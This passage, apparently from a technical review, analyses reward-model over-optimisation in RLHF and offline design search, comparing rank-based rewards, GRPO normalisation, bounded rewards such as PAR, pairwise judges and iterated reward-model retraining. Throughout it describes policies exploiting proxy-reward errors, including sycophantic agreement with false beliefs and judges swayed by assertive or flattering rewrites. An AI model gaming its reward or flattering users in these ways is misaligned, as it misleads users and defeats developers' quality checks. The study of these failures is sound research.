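| 2.8-billion-parameter policy | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
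| 1-billion-parameter policy | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Same size, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Same size, different gold-standard model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Variance predicts the proxy gain much better than the gold gain, as expected if it determines how fast a policy moves but not whether it moves in the right direction. The correlations are rough because each uses only six rewards, and the strongest results come from the main set-up. In the third set-up, the reward models had similar variances, so differences in variance could account for less of the variation in gains.

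Tests of four publicly available reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, gave further evidence. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy. Training with it raised the proxy score by 0.90 and the gold score by 0.27. GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which had lower variance and higher accuracy, raised the proxy score by only 0.49 and the gold score by 0.28. The 8-billion-parameter model produced the largest gold gain, 0.32, although it ranked third of the four on RewardBench. Different reward models did best on other policies.

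In more recent experiments, benchmark accuracy was also a poor guide to which reward model would train the best policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a negative correlation between accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer version of the benchmark, and the policy's improvement. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set predicted improvement much better.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models that score responses during training. An 8-billion-parameter judge was accurate on a fixed test set but gave nearly identical rewards to the four responses in each group examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave rewards that differed more within groups, and it trained the best policy in the comparison. These reward differences were checked on only eight groups per judge, all taken after 800 training steps. By then, each policy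 had learned to get high scores from its own judge, so training may partly explain the lack of variation.

### Which failures make a proxy more exploitable

Low reward variance mainly slows training. It delays both genuine improvements and exploitation, so it offers no lasting protection against over-optimisation. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant may not help either, because it also amplifies the sampling noise in the gradient estimates. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, this rescaling didn't change the results.

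A temperature that is too low causes more exploitation only if the proxy makes order errors. A formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, helps to show why. For any bounded quantity g, such as the gold score, the best policy under a KL penalty changes the average of g on a prompt by

Cov(g, exp(r/τ)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance under the reference policy and Z is the average of exp(r/τ). The covariance equals half the average, over two independently drawn responses y and y′, of

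(g(y) − g(y′)) · (exp(r(y)/τ) − exp(r(y′)/τ))

If the proxy orders every pair correctly, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so the average gold score can't fall below the reference policy's. Lowering τ further is equivalent to applying another KL-penalised step from the current best policy, so by the same argument the average gold score never falls as optimisation gets stronger. The policy may drift further than the developer wanted, but on a single prompt the exact solution doesn't over-optimise.

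When a proxy reward ranks some bad responses above good ones, its scale determines how much optimisation it takes to exploit that error. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief, and note that a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can reverse the effect of training. Suppose half the reference policy's responses correct the user and have a proxy score of 1. The other half agree with the user; 99% of these score 0 and 1% score 2. At τ = 1, the best policy agrees 28% of the time, down from 50%. If the rare responses score 10 instead of 2, the order is the same but the policy agrees 99% of the time. Keeping the original scores but lowering τ to 0.1 has almost the same effect.

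The failure to preserve averages is the only one of the three that can lower the gold score without any order errors. It does so when shared parameters or uncertain results force a trade-off between a gain in one place and a loss in another. It can also do so on a single prompt if training stops early. Suppose a policy gives one common response half the time, with a gold score of 6 and a proxy score of 2. It spreads the other half of its probability over thousands of rare responses, of which 40% score 10 on both measures and 60% score 0. The rare responses average 4 on both, so the common response is worse than their average on the proxy but better on gold. In a tabular policy, the gradient for each rare response is tiny, so training first moves probability away from the common response. The average proxy score rises from 3 towards 4 while the average gold score falls from 5 towards 4. The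 gold score recovers only much later, when the policy has learned which rare responses score 10.

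## Whether rank-based rewards reduce over-optimisation in training

A trained policy is sensitive to the scale of its reward because its objective averages scores. One remedy is to replace each score with a rank before the update, so that any two proxy rewards that order the candidates the same way produce the same training. Search algorithms have worked this way for years, and researchers have recently tried it on language and image models. However, ranking also changes what the policy optimises, and most of the improvements reported so far have other explanations, such as weaker optimisation or a better judge.

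### Fitness shaping in evolution strategies

CMA-ES, the evolution strategy described earlier, searches by repeatedly adjusting a normal distribution over designs. Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, extend the idea to any smooth family of probability distributions. An obvious way to improve such a distribution is to follow the gradient of its average score, but the average depends on the size of the scores. Ollivier and colleagues instead draw N candidates, sort them from best to worst, and give the candidate in place i the weight

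wᵢ = (1/N) · w((i − ½)/N)

where w is a decreasing function chosen in advance. The simplest choice is 1 for the best half of the candidates and 0 for the rest. The update then shifts the distribution towards the candidates with high weights. Scores affect only the sorting, so a monotone rescaling leaves every update unchanged. Unlike the theorem about finding the best design, this result concerns a learned distribution, which is what a policy is.

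Researchers in natural evolution strategies, a related family of methods, call this replacement of scores with rank-based weights "fitness shaping". They derived their algorithms from the average score and added the ranks afterwards as a practical fix. Ollivier and colleagues prove that with large samples the rank-based update follows the gradient of the average weight, provided the weights come from the distribution before the step. If the algorithm re-ranked candidates as the distribution moved, the average weight would never change, because the best half always contains exactly half the candidates.

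Training therefore improves a quantile of the score. If w rewards the best half, the median score never falls. Ollivier and colleagues prove this for infinitely small steps and exact averages. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto and Ollivier, 2012) extends the guarantee to any step size up to 1.

The average score can fall while the median rises. Suppose a policy can mix a safe action worth 6 with a gamble that yields 10 with probability 51% and 0 otherwise. At an even mix, 25.5% of outcomes score 10, half score 6 and 24.5% score 0. The best half contains every 10 and 49% of the 6s, so the gamble earns an average weight of 0.51 and the safe action 0.49. The gamble also earns more weight at every other mix. A policy that starts out almost always safe will therefore end up always gambling, which raises its median from 6 to 10 and lowers its average from 6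 to 5.1.

Rank-based weights limit the damage from extreme proxy scores. The variance of w caps how fast the distribution can change, so a huge score can't cause a huge update, as it can with the heavy-tailed rewards discussed earlier. But like percentile rewards, rank-based weights don't correct errors in the order of candidates.

### What GRPO's normalisation leaves in

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used alternative to PPO for language models. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. GRPO has no critic and compares responses with one another instead. It draws a group of G responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage,

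Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the advantages. A nonlinear rescaling does change them, as a group of four responses shows. The last column instead spaces the advantages evenly by rank.

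| Response | GRPO, rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 | GRPO, rewards 1, 2, 3, 100 | Rank-based, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.34 | −0.60 | −2.00 |
| Second-lowest | −0.45 | −0.58 | −0.67 |
| Second-highest | 0.45 | −0.55 | 0.67 |
| Highest | 1.34 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

The order is the same in both groups, but the advantage of the second-highest response changes sign, so GRPO makes that response more probable in the first group and less probable in the second. If the reward of 100 is a scale error, ranking prevents GRPO from making a good response less probable. If it is an order error, and the response with that reward is actually the worst of the four, ranking still gives it the largest advantage.

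GRPO already partly limits the effect of extreme scores. If the top reward were a million instead of 100, its advantage would still be 1.73, because no advantage in a group of G can exceed √(G − 1). Ranking therefore adds less to GRPO than to a method that uses raw scores.

Normalising rewards within each group also removes differences in scale between prompts, so rewards of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 give the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 4. This helps when a reward model's score gaps are arbitrarily larger on some prompts than on others. But normalising, like ranking within a group, also discards any real difference in stakes between prompts, which Whitfill and Slocum argue a developer needs to know.

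### Ranking within the group

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace GRPO's advantages with the rank-based ones in the table. If ρ is a response's place in its group, counting from the best, its advantage is

A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1)/(G − 1)

They argue that reward models trained on pairs judge which response is better more reliably than they judge how much better it is. To test this, they trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, drawing eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 then compared the output of the policy trained on rank-based rewards with that of a GRPO policy trained for the same number of steps. For the largest model, GPT-5 preferred the rank-based policy 57% of the time on summaries and 53% of the time on chat, averaged over eight checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

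The comparison at equal steps mixes two changes, because rank-based advantages are also larger. Their mean square is

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

compared with 1 for GRPO. With eight responses per group, this is 1.71, so a typical advantage is about 31% larger. Choi and colleagues derive this themselves and conclude that their method makes larger updates and moves away from the reference policy faster. Larger advantages also make a fixed KL penalty count for less. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31 would have shown how much of the gain came from size alone.

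Other results also suggest that ranking mainly sped up training. On summaries and chat, the ranked policies reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the steps, and at that point GPT-5 preferred them to the final GRPO policies only 50–53% of the time. The validation reward is the proxy score, so reaching it sooner doesn't show whether ranking reduces over-optimisation. Win rates between two policies also can't show a decline if both get worse together. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether ranking delays the fall in the gold score or brings it forward.

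*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about order errors. They train on tasks with checkable answers and use a process reward model, which scores the steps of a response's reasoning. Their method ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, and uses the reward model only to order responses within each class. In one example with six responses, a wrong answer has the highest reward-model score. Ranking by that score alone gives it an advantage of +2, while their method gives it −0.4.

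Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.0% accuracy at assessing clinical trials for risk of bias. Ranking by the reward model alone raised this to 54.7%, GRPO with a correctness reward to 57.7%, and the combined ranking to 59.5%. The first two methods used different rewards, so the three-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of ranking and more likely reflects the value of knowing which answers are right. Pronesti and colleagues report that their method also beat tuned weighted sums of the two rewards, so giving correctness strict priority seems to help too. They point out that keeping advantages between −2 and 2 removes the very large advantage that GRPO gives to a single correct response in a big group of wrong ones, but doesn't make the updates less noisy.

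### Ranking against a fixed reference

A response can also be ranked against a fixed set of alternatives. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) sample and score responses from the reference policy before training starts. The quantile reward u of a new response is the share of those reference responses that score no higher, so it estimates the percentile reward considered earlier.

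This choice also solves a computational problem. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty contains a constant, Z, that is usually too hard to calculate. DPO avoids it by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so that Z cancels. With quantile rewards, the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/τ) du = τ(exp(1/τ) − 1)

The method can therefore train on single responses, by fitting τ · log(π/π₀) to u − τ · log Z. For comparison, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if raw rewards followed a standard normal distribution, estimating Z from them would take about 10⁴⁰ samples at τ = 0.1.

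The target policy turns out to be nearly the same as best-of-n. Under it, a response's position u in the proxy's ranking has density exp(u/τ)/Z, which for small τ is close to

(1/τ) · exp(−(1 − u)/τ)

Near the top of the ranking, the density for best-of-n is close to n · exp(−n(1 − u)). This agrees with the density for percentile rewards when τ = 1/n, which explains why the two methods gave nearly the same gold scores in the 1,000-answer example.

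Unlike quantile rewards, ranks within the current group push the policy to climb the proxy's ranking as strongly late in training as at the start. Suppose all of a policy's responses now score higher than 99% of the reference responses. Their quantile rewards differ by at most 0.01, which the KL penalty can easily outweigh, but their group ranks still run from −2 to 2.

The number of reference responses also matters. With 20 of them, any response that outscores all 20 gets the maximum reward, so the policy gets no extra reward for moving further up the ranking. This resembles Sriraman and Block's rule of picking at random from the top fraction, and may be a useful safeguard when the ranking is unreliable at the very top. Matrenok and colleagues found that more reference responses improved performance, which suggests the finer ranking was informative in their experiments.

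They compared their method with three others, tuning each in more than 200 settings. Two of these, DPO and SimPO, learn from preference pairs, and the third, REBEL, learns from raw reward differences. On programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, the starting model passed 20.9% of tests on average. Training with quantile rewards raised this to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO. On chat tasks, policies trained with quantile rewards or REBEL showed less bias towards long responses than those trained with DPO or SimPO. Ranking can't be the reason, since REBEL uses raw magnitudes. The more likely cause is that DPO and SimPO reduce the reward model's scores to a winner and a loser. In none of these comparisons did they test whether further optimisation lowers the gold score.

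### Bounding the reward

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on over-optimisation. Its reward, Preference as Reward (PAR), is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the proxy score of the policy's response and r_ref is the proxy score of a response from the reference policy. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's response beats the reference response. It lies between 0 and 1, rises fastest when the two scores are equal, and levels off as r rises further above r_ref.

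They trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B with PPO on several transformations of one reward model's scores. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the resulting policies with the starting policy, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The table gives win rates adjusted for length after one pass through the data.

| Reward used for training | Order of responses to a prompt | Bounded? | Win rate |
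|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Unchanged | No | 0.1% |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | Unchanged | No | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | Ties at both ends | Yes, but the bounds move | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the margin over a high reference score | Unchanged | Only from above | 47.6% |
| Rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | Unchanged | Yes | 67.0% |
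| PAR | Unchanged | Yes | 70.8% |

With the raw score as the reward, PPO over-optimised so badly that the policy lost almost every comparison. One such policy, asked for slides on the use of computer chips in aerospace, wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics". Five of the six rewards rank the responses to a prompt identically at any given moment, so order can't explain why their win rates range from almost zero to 71%.

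Much of the effect probably comes from the strength of optimisation. Standardising the scores and rescaling them to 0–1 are both linear, so the results differ only by a constant and a factor. But rescaling compresses the full range of scores seen so far into one unit while the KL penalty stays the same, which amounts to raising the temperature. In a separate test with the raw score, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score and improved the win rate. Capping the raw score had a similar effect.

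The shape of PAR's curve seems to matter in longer training. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass, the win rate fell under the 0–1 reward but stayed high under PAR. They also found that the win probability implied by the reward model agreed with the win rate measured by DeepSeek-V3 only up to about 0.8, so a reward that levels off there pushes the policy less strongly into the range where the reward model is unreliable.

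PAR's gain comes from both bounding the score and comparing it with the score of a reference answer. Applying the curve to the raw score, without subtracting r_ref, worked much worse, as it did for the log-sigmoid reward described earlier. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

Using a better reward model produced a similar result. Averaging the weights of five reward models, without changing the shape of the reward, gave a win rate of 60.7%, which also declined in the second pass.

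Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between PAR and raw scores on other models and algorithms. With PPO, PAR prevented severe failures in three of four base models. Some of these failures involved more than over-optimisation. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2, the proxy score rose without a matching gain in quality and then collapsed, which suggests that training was also unstable. Fu and colleagues think PAR helps largely by making rewards easier for PPO's critic to predict.

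The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under raw scores fell from about 68% to 52% as the proxy score kept rising. With PAR, the win rate also fell as the proxy score rose, but it ended near 62%. DPO reached about 74%. On Qwen3-4B, raw scores finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% against 81%.

GRPO's normalisation may also partly undo PAR's limit on rewards. Suppose four responses have proxy scores 3, 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference answer. PAR turns these into rewards of 0.953, 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, so there is little left to gain. GRPO then divides by their tiny standard deviation, giving advantages of −1.64, 0.04, 0.68 and 0.92. The update as a whole is as large as it would be with raw scores, although the best response gets a smaller advantage.

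PAR had a limited effect on the best win rate reached during training. It mainly helped by keeping the policy near its peak for longer, which makes it easier to stop training in time. Two of the paper's authors judged 200 examples by hand and preferred the PAR policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of them, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

### Win rates in place of scores

In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces scores with win rates. For each prompt, the model generates eight images, and a comparator judges all 28 pairs. An image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. GRPO then standardises the win rates as it would any other reward.

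Training the image model FLUX.1-dev on scores from a reward model called UnifiedReward caused visible over-optimisation. The scores rose steadily while the images became unnaturally dark. With another reward model, HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160.

Wang and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to what they call an illusory advantage. The reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and GRPO turned these trivial differences into large advantages by dividing by the standard deviation. They argue that win rates avoid this because they are spread more widely.

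That explanation is incomplete, because GRPO standardises the win rates too. If a group of eight has no ties or cycles, its advantages are always ±0.22, ±0.65, ±1.09 and ±1.53, however similar the images are. Their mean square is 1, as it is for standardised scores, so win rates amplify trivial differences just as much. Win rates do limit the advantage of outliers. An image far above the other seven can have an advantage of up to 2.65 with scores, but it gets 1.53 with win rates.

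Wang and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the new judge. They converted UnifiedReward's scores to win rates by comparing the scores within each group, then trained on the win rates. UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images match their prompts.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
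| Win rates from the same scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise comparator | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Converting the scores to win rates, which keeps only the order of the images, accounts for 0.7 of the 5.8 points between the second and last rows on UniGenBench, and for about a quarter of the gain on GenEval. The rest came with the switch to a different model that compares two images together. The conversion made almost no difference on three measures of image quality that were not used in training.

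The sample images are more favourable, because the drift towards dark pictures was much weaker after the conversion. Since the reward model stayed the same, this is the best evidence so far that discarding magnitudes can reduce over-optimisation in training. The evidence is limited, because the effect shows mainly in example images and the ablation used UnifiedReward, whose policy still scored above the original model on both benchmarks. HPSv2 would have been a harder test, since training on it lowered the UniGenBench score from 61.3 to 58.8.

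The comparator's errors matter more once the policy depends on its judgments. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of these judgments at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. But a consistent bias would be more dangerous than random errors, which a policy can't learn to exploit because they favour no particular kind of image.

### Whether pairwise judges are easier to mislead

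In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) looked for such a bias in language models that act as judges. They asked four models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, either to choose between two responses or to score each one separately from 1 to 7. They then had a model rewrite some responses to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged.

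In the first test, they rewrote the response that a judge had rejected and asked the judge again. Pairwise judgements switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases, and absolute scores did so in about 9%. The gap was similar for all four judges and all three styles. The questions were open-ended and had no verified answer, so some switches may reflect better writing.

A second test used instructions that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs or the presence of certain keywords. Pairwise judgements and absolute scores both usually identified the response that followed the instructions, especially when the other response broke several. When the worse response was made more assertive, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, particularly if that response broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of absolute scores hardly changed, so their stability in the first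 test was not simply due to insensitivity to differences between responses.

This evidence counts against pairwise judging, but not against using only the order of the scores. Tripathi and colleagues also built leaderboards of six language models and made the answers from the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Under pairwise judging, those models rose sharply. Under absolute scoring they moved less, even though the researchers had converted the scores into wins and losses before computing the leaderboard. The bias arose when the judge saw two responses side by side, and discarding the size of the scores afterwards did no harm.

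A developer could therefore score responses separately and rank them by score. Wang and colleagues tried this in their ablation, but got better results from direct comparisons. Both findings may be right, since one concerns a comparator trained to judge images and the other concerns general language models following a written prompt. Training a policy against each kind of text judge would show whether the more easily misled judge also leads to more over-optimisation, but neither study did this.

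Pairwise judges also rarely report ties. When two responses followed all the instructions equally well, absolute scores were equal in 85–93% of cases, but pairwise judges reported a tie in only 2–7%. Group normalisation makes this worse. If an absolute judge gives eight equally good responses the same score, their advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. If a pairwise judge prefers the more assertive response each time, the win rates range from 0 to 1, and GRPO turns these into an update as large as for a group with real differences in quality. Pronesti and colleagues give tied responses the same rank, but that helps only if the judge reports the tie.

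## How much protection comes from fresh evaluations

Surrogate-assisted search measures promising candidates on the real objective and returns the best one it has measured, a safeguard that policy training usually lacks. Ranking surrogates have done well in such searches, but these measurements may have protected against over-optimisation more than the ranking did.

### Why a misled search doesn't lose ground

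Suppose a search has measured t candidates, and write Bₜ for the highest gold score among them. After it measures one more candidate, x, the best score is

Bₜ₊₁ = max(Bₜ, f(x))

where f is the gold score. The best score can't fall, however badly the surrogate chose x.

In the earlier example, the proxy ranks ten worthless answers above 990 correctly ordered ones. Suppose the search already has an answer worth 0.5, and each round it measures the three unmeasured answers with the highest proxy scores, much as RI-SHM measures three layouts. The first three rounds measure nine worthless answers, so the search still returns the answer worth 0.5. The fourth round measures the last worthless answer and the two best answers in the set, and the search now returns an answer worth 1. The proxy's errors have wasted ten evaluations. This matters because nine random evaluations would on average have found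 an answer worth about 0.9, and with more overrated answers the search could use all its evaluations without improving on 0.5. But an optimiser that relied only on proxy scores would have returned a worthless answer.

Fresh evaluations protect ranking and regression surrogates equally well. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, even the regression network that ordered fewer than half the pairs correctly couldn't make the returned layout worse than the best of the initial sample. Since all four surrogates had this protection, it doesn't explain why RankNet found better layouts than the others. RankNet's results are evidence that ranking can make better use of a limited number of evaluations, but not that a ranking surrogate is hard to exploit, because the search discards exploited layouts as soon as it measures them. Testing for exploitation would require reporting the gold score of the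 surrogate's top-ranked candidate in each round, even when that score is poor.

Training a policy against a frozen reward model has no such step. PPO updates the policy to raise the average proxy score, and nothing reverses an update if the gold score falls.

Developers can imitate the search by saving copies of the policy during training, having people compare their responses, and keeping the best copy. This takes more work than measuring a design, because the quality of a policy is an average over many prompts. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√n for n comparisons, so distinguishing 52% from 50% by two standard errors takes 2,500 comparisons for each saved copy. The check also covers only average performance. A deployed policy produces new responses that nobody has evaluated, unlike a layout that engineers measured before building it.

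### What the best of 128 designs can hide

Offline methods take no measurements while they search, but the standard benchmark, *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022), in effect adds one round of real evaluations at the end. The paper notes that producing a single optimal design from offline data is very difficult, so researchers usually let a method propose several. Design-Bench allows 128 proposals, evaluates them all and reports the best score, averaged over eight runs. Its results therefore show only in part how surrogates behave without correction.

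A method can therefore score well even if most of its proposals exploit the surrogate's errors. If each proposal independently had a 5% chance of being excellent, the chance of at least one excellent design among 128 would be

1 − 0.95¹²⁸ ≈ 99.9%

Actual proposals from one surrogate are likely to share its errors, so the chance would be lower, but the results include a case nearly this extreme. Tan and colleagues report scores for the Ant task on a scale where 0 is the worst score in the full dataset and 1 is the best. CMA-ES achieved 1.71, the highest score of any method, but the median score of its 128 proposals was −0.04, so at least half of them were worse than the worst design in the dataset.

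Tan and colleagues also give medians for their ranking method, RaM, and for ordinary gradient ascent on a squared-error surrogate. The table compares the two, using the ListNet version of RaM. The second column gives the best design in the training data.

| Task | Best known design | Regression, best of 128 | ListNet, best of 128 | Regression, median | ListNet, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.949 | 0.136 | 0.579 |
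| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.962 | 0.581 | 0.888 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.471 | 0.359 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.582 | 0.552 |
| TF-Bind-10 | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.670 | 0.470 | 0.467 |

ListNet beats regression on every task when each method is judged by the best of its 128 proposals. When judged by the median proposal, ListNet is much better on the two robot tasks and worse on the other three, although only the loss on Superconductor is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On that task, the typical ListNet proposal is worse than a design the engineers already had, while the typical regression proposal is better than that design.

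The average ranks among all 22 methods show the same weakening. ListNet is still first by the median, but its average rank worsens from 2.2 to 7.4, slightly ahead of two earlier methods, Tri-Mentoring and Match-OPT, at 8.0 each. RankCosine worsens from 2.7 to 11.0. That is almost level with plain regression, at 11.2, and behind gradient ascent on the mean of several regression surrogates, at 9.2. Most of the advantage of the two ranking losses therefore depends on having real evaluations to pick the best proposal.

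Only the stability on Ant and D'Kitty remains, and it may not come from ranking either. When methods were scored by the best of 128 designs, the squared-error version of RaM did almost as well on Ant as the ListNet version. Tan and colleagues publish no medians for the squared-error version, or for RaM trained with RankNet, so the medians can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the rest of the method. A good median can also result from barely changing the designs. Gradient ascent starts from the best designs in the dataset, so a surrogate that hardly moves them will have a median close to their original scores.

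The median describes a typical proposal among the 128, but an engineer who could build only one design would probably choose the one with the highest proxy score. That design is the most exposed to over-optimisation, and neither the median nor the best of 128 gives its gold score. On Superconductor, even the gold score is a prediction, made by a random forest that Trabucco and colleagues use as the true objective. The forest's ranking of held-out materials has a correlation of 0.92 with the measured ranking.

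Other researchers have chosen measures that include the failures. *Offline Stochastic Optimization of Black-Box Objective Functions* (2024) reports the average true value of 128 attempts, so each exploited design lowers the average. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025), which proposes an addition to existing methods, reports the 75th percentile as well as the median. At the 75th percentile, the addition raised the score in 24 of 66 cases, by 2.1% on average, and lowered it in 20, by 0.6%.

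Qian and colleagues also use the best of 128 designs as the main measure in their benchmark. They re-ran the ranking method and placed it second of 25, with an average rank of 4.8 against 3.1 for their own method. One of their experiments shows how much the final evaluations matter. They took the 2,048 designs with the highest proxy scores, sorted them into 128 clusters of similar designs and submitted the highest-scoring design from each. This raised the best score on all five tasks compared with submitting the top 128. Submitting varied designs makes sense when only the best one counts, because a single error in the surrogate is then less likely to spoil them all.

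### Retraining the reward model on new responses

In a search, real evaluations also give the surrogate new training data. In RLHF, developers can likewise collect labels on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how far this reduces over-optimisation.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training, usually with eight random seeds. In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold-standard reward model labelled the better one. A new 70-million-parameter proxy learned from these labels with the pairwise logistic loss. PPO then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty. The researchers tracked the gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions.

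In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and it became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high divergences. Every proxy used the same pairwise loss, so learning from comparisons did not prevent the first-round collapse, and a change of loss can't explain the later improvement.

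More data explains part of the gain. The best results came from training each new proxy on all the labels collected so far, which by the fourth round were four times as many as in the first. The first proxy was also short of data, since Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. But Wolf and colleagues also tested two options that kept the amount of training data constant, one using only the newest labels (with four seeds instead of eight) and the other using a sample from all rounds. Both did much better than the first round, so labels on the policy's recent responses helped even without an increase in number. A proxy trained on 4,000 labels for the original policy's responses would have shown how much of the remaining gain came from freshness.

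Improvements from retraining slowed after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after giving both the same mean and variance. In every round the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first. A retrained proxy is reliable near the responses it was just trained on, but further optimisation moves the policy away from them.

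The starting policy also mattered. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, over-optimisation in the early rounds did lasting damage. The average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the proxy kept receiving new labels. With labels combined in the same way, policies that restarted from the original model improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the lasting damage to prolonged optimisation, which had made the policy's responses less varied. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy brought steady improvement on average but could not rescue the runs that had over-optimised badly.

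A surrogate-assisted search uses new measurements both to correct the surrogate and to keep its best candidate automatically. In RLHF, new labels correct the reward model but don't repair a policy that is already damaged, so discarding that policy takes a separate decision. Restarting from the original model removes the damage, but it also throws away any real improvements.

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models and optimising the average or the lowest of their scores. With 70-million-parameter proxies, the average gave no significant gain over the newest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, both methods came close to the results of training on all the labels by the fourth round. Neither method uses only the order of candidates, because the combined score depends on the relative scales of the proxies' scores.

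### Human judges as the source of fresh evaluations

The labels in this experiment came from a model that could score any number of responses. Measuring the gold score every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions meant scoring 40,000 responses in each round. At one minute each, people would need about 670 hours to score those responses and 17 hours to label the 1,000 training pairs. Developers who rely on human labels may therefore have time to refresh a reward model but not to monitor the policy this closely, although they could monitor less often or on fewer prompts. Wolf and colleagues note that research on collecting preferences during DPO training has mostly examined how to manage with fewer labels.

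Human judgements are also noisy, and noise breaks the guarantee that the best candidate never gets worse. Suppose people choose the better of two responses 84% of the time, roughly the rate implied by the agreement between InstructGPT's labellers. A search keeps its best response so far and replaces it whenever a judge prefers a new one. If the next ten candidates are all worse, the chance that the search still has its best response is 0.84¹⁰, or 17%. Following the majority of five people for each comparison raises the chance to 72%, but requires five times as many labels. A simulator that always returns the same coverage for the same layout doesn't have this problem.

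Majority votes help only if the judges make different mistakes. A reward model learns from people's choices, so if people tend to mistake a confident falsehood for a good answer, the reward model will probably learn the same mistake. New labels from the same people will then confirm the error. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues couldn't reveal this, because the model that supplied the labels also defined the gold score, so every label was correct by construction.

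In the 1,000-answer example, suppose the ten worthless answers are confident falsehoods that judges rate above everything else. The search measures one in the first round, and it replaces the answer worth 0.5. From then on, the rule that protected the search makes it keep the falsehood, because no honest answer will receive a higher rating. Ranking the answers instead of scoring them would make no difference, since the judges have the order wrong. The developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the judges' impressions, such as running a program's tests or looking up the claim in a reliable source.
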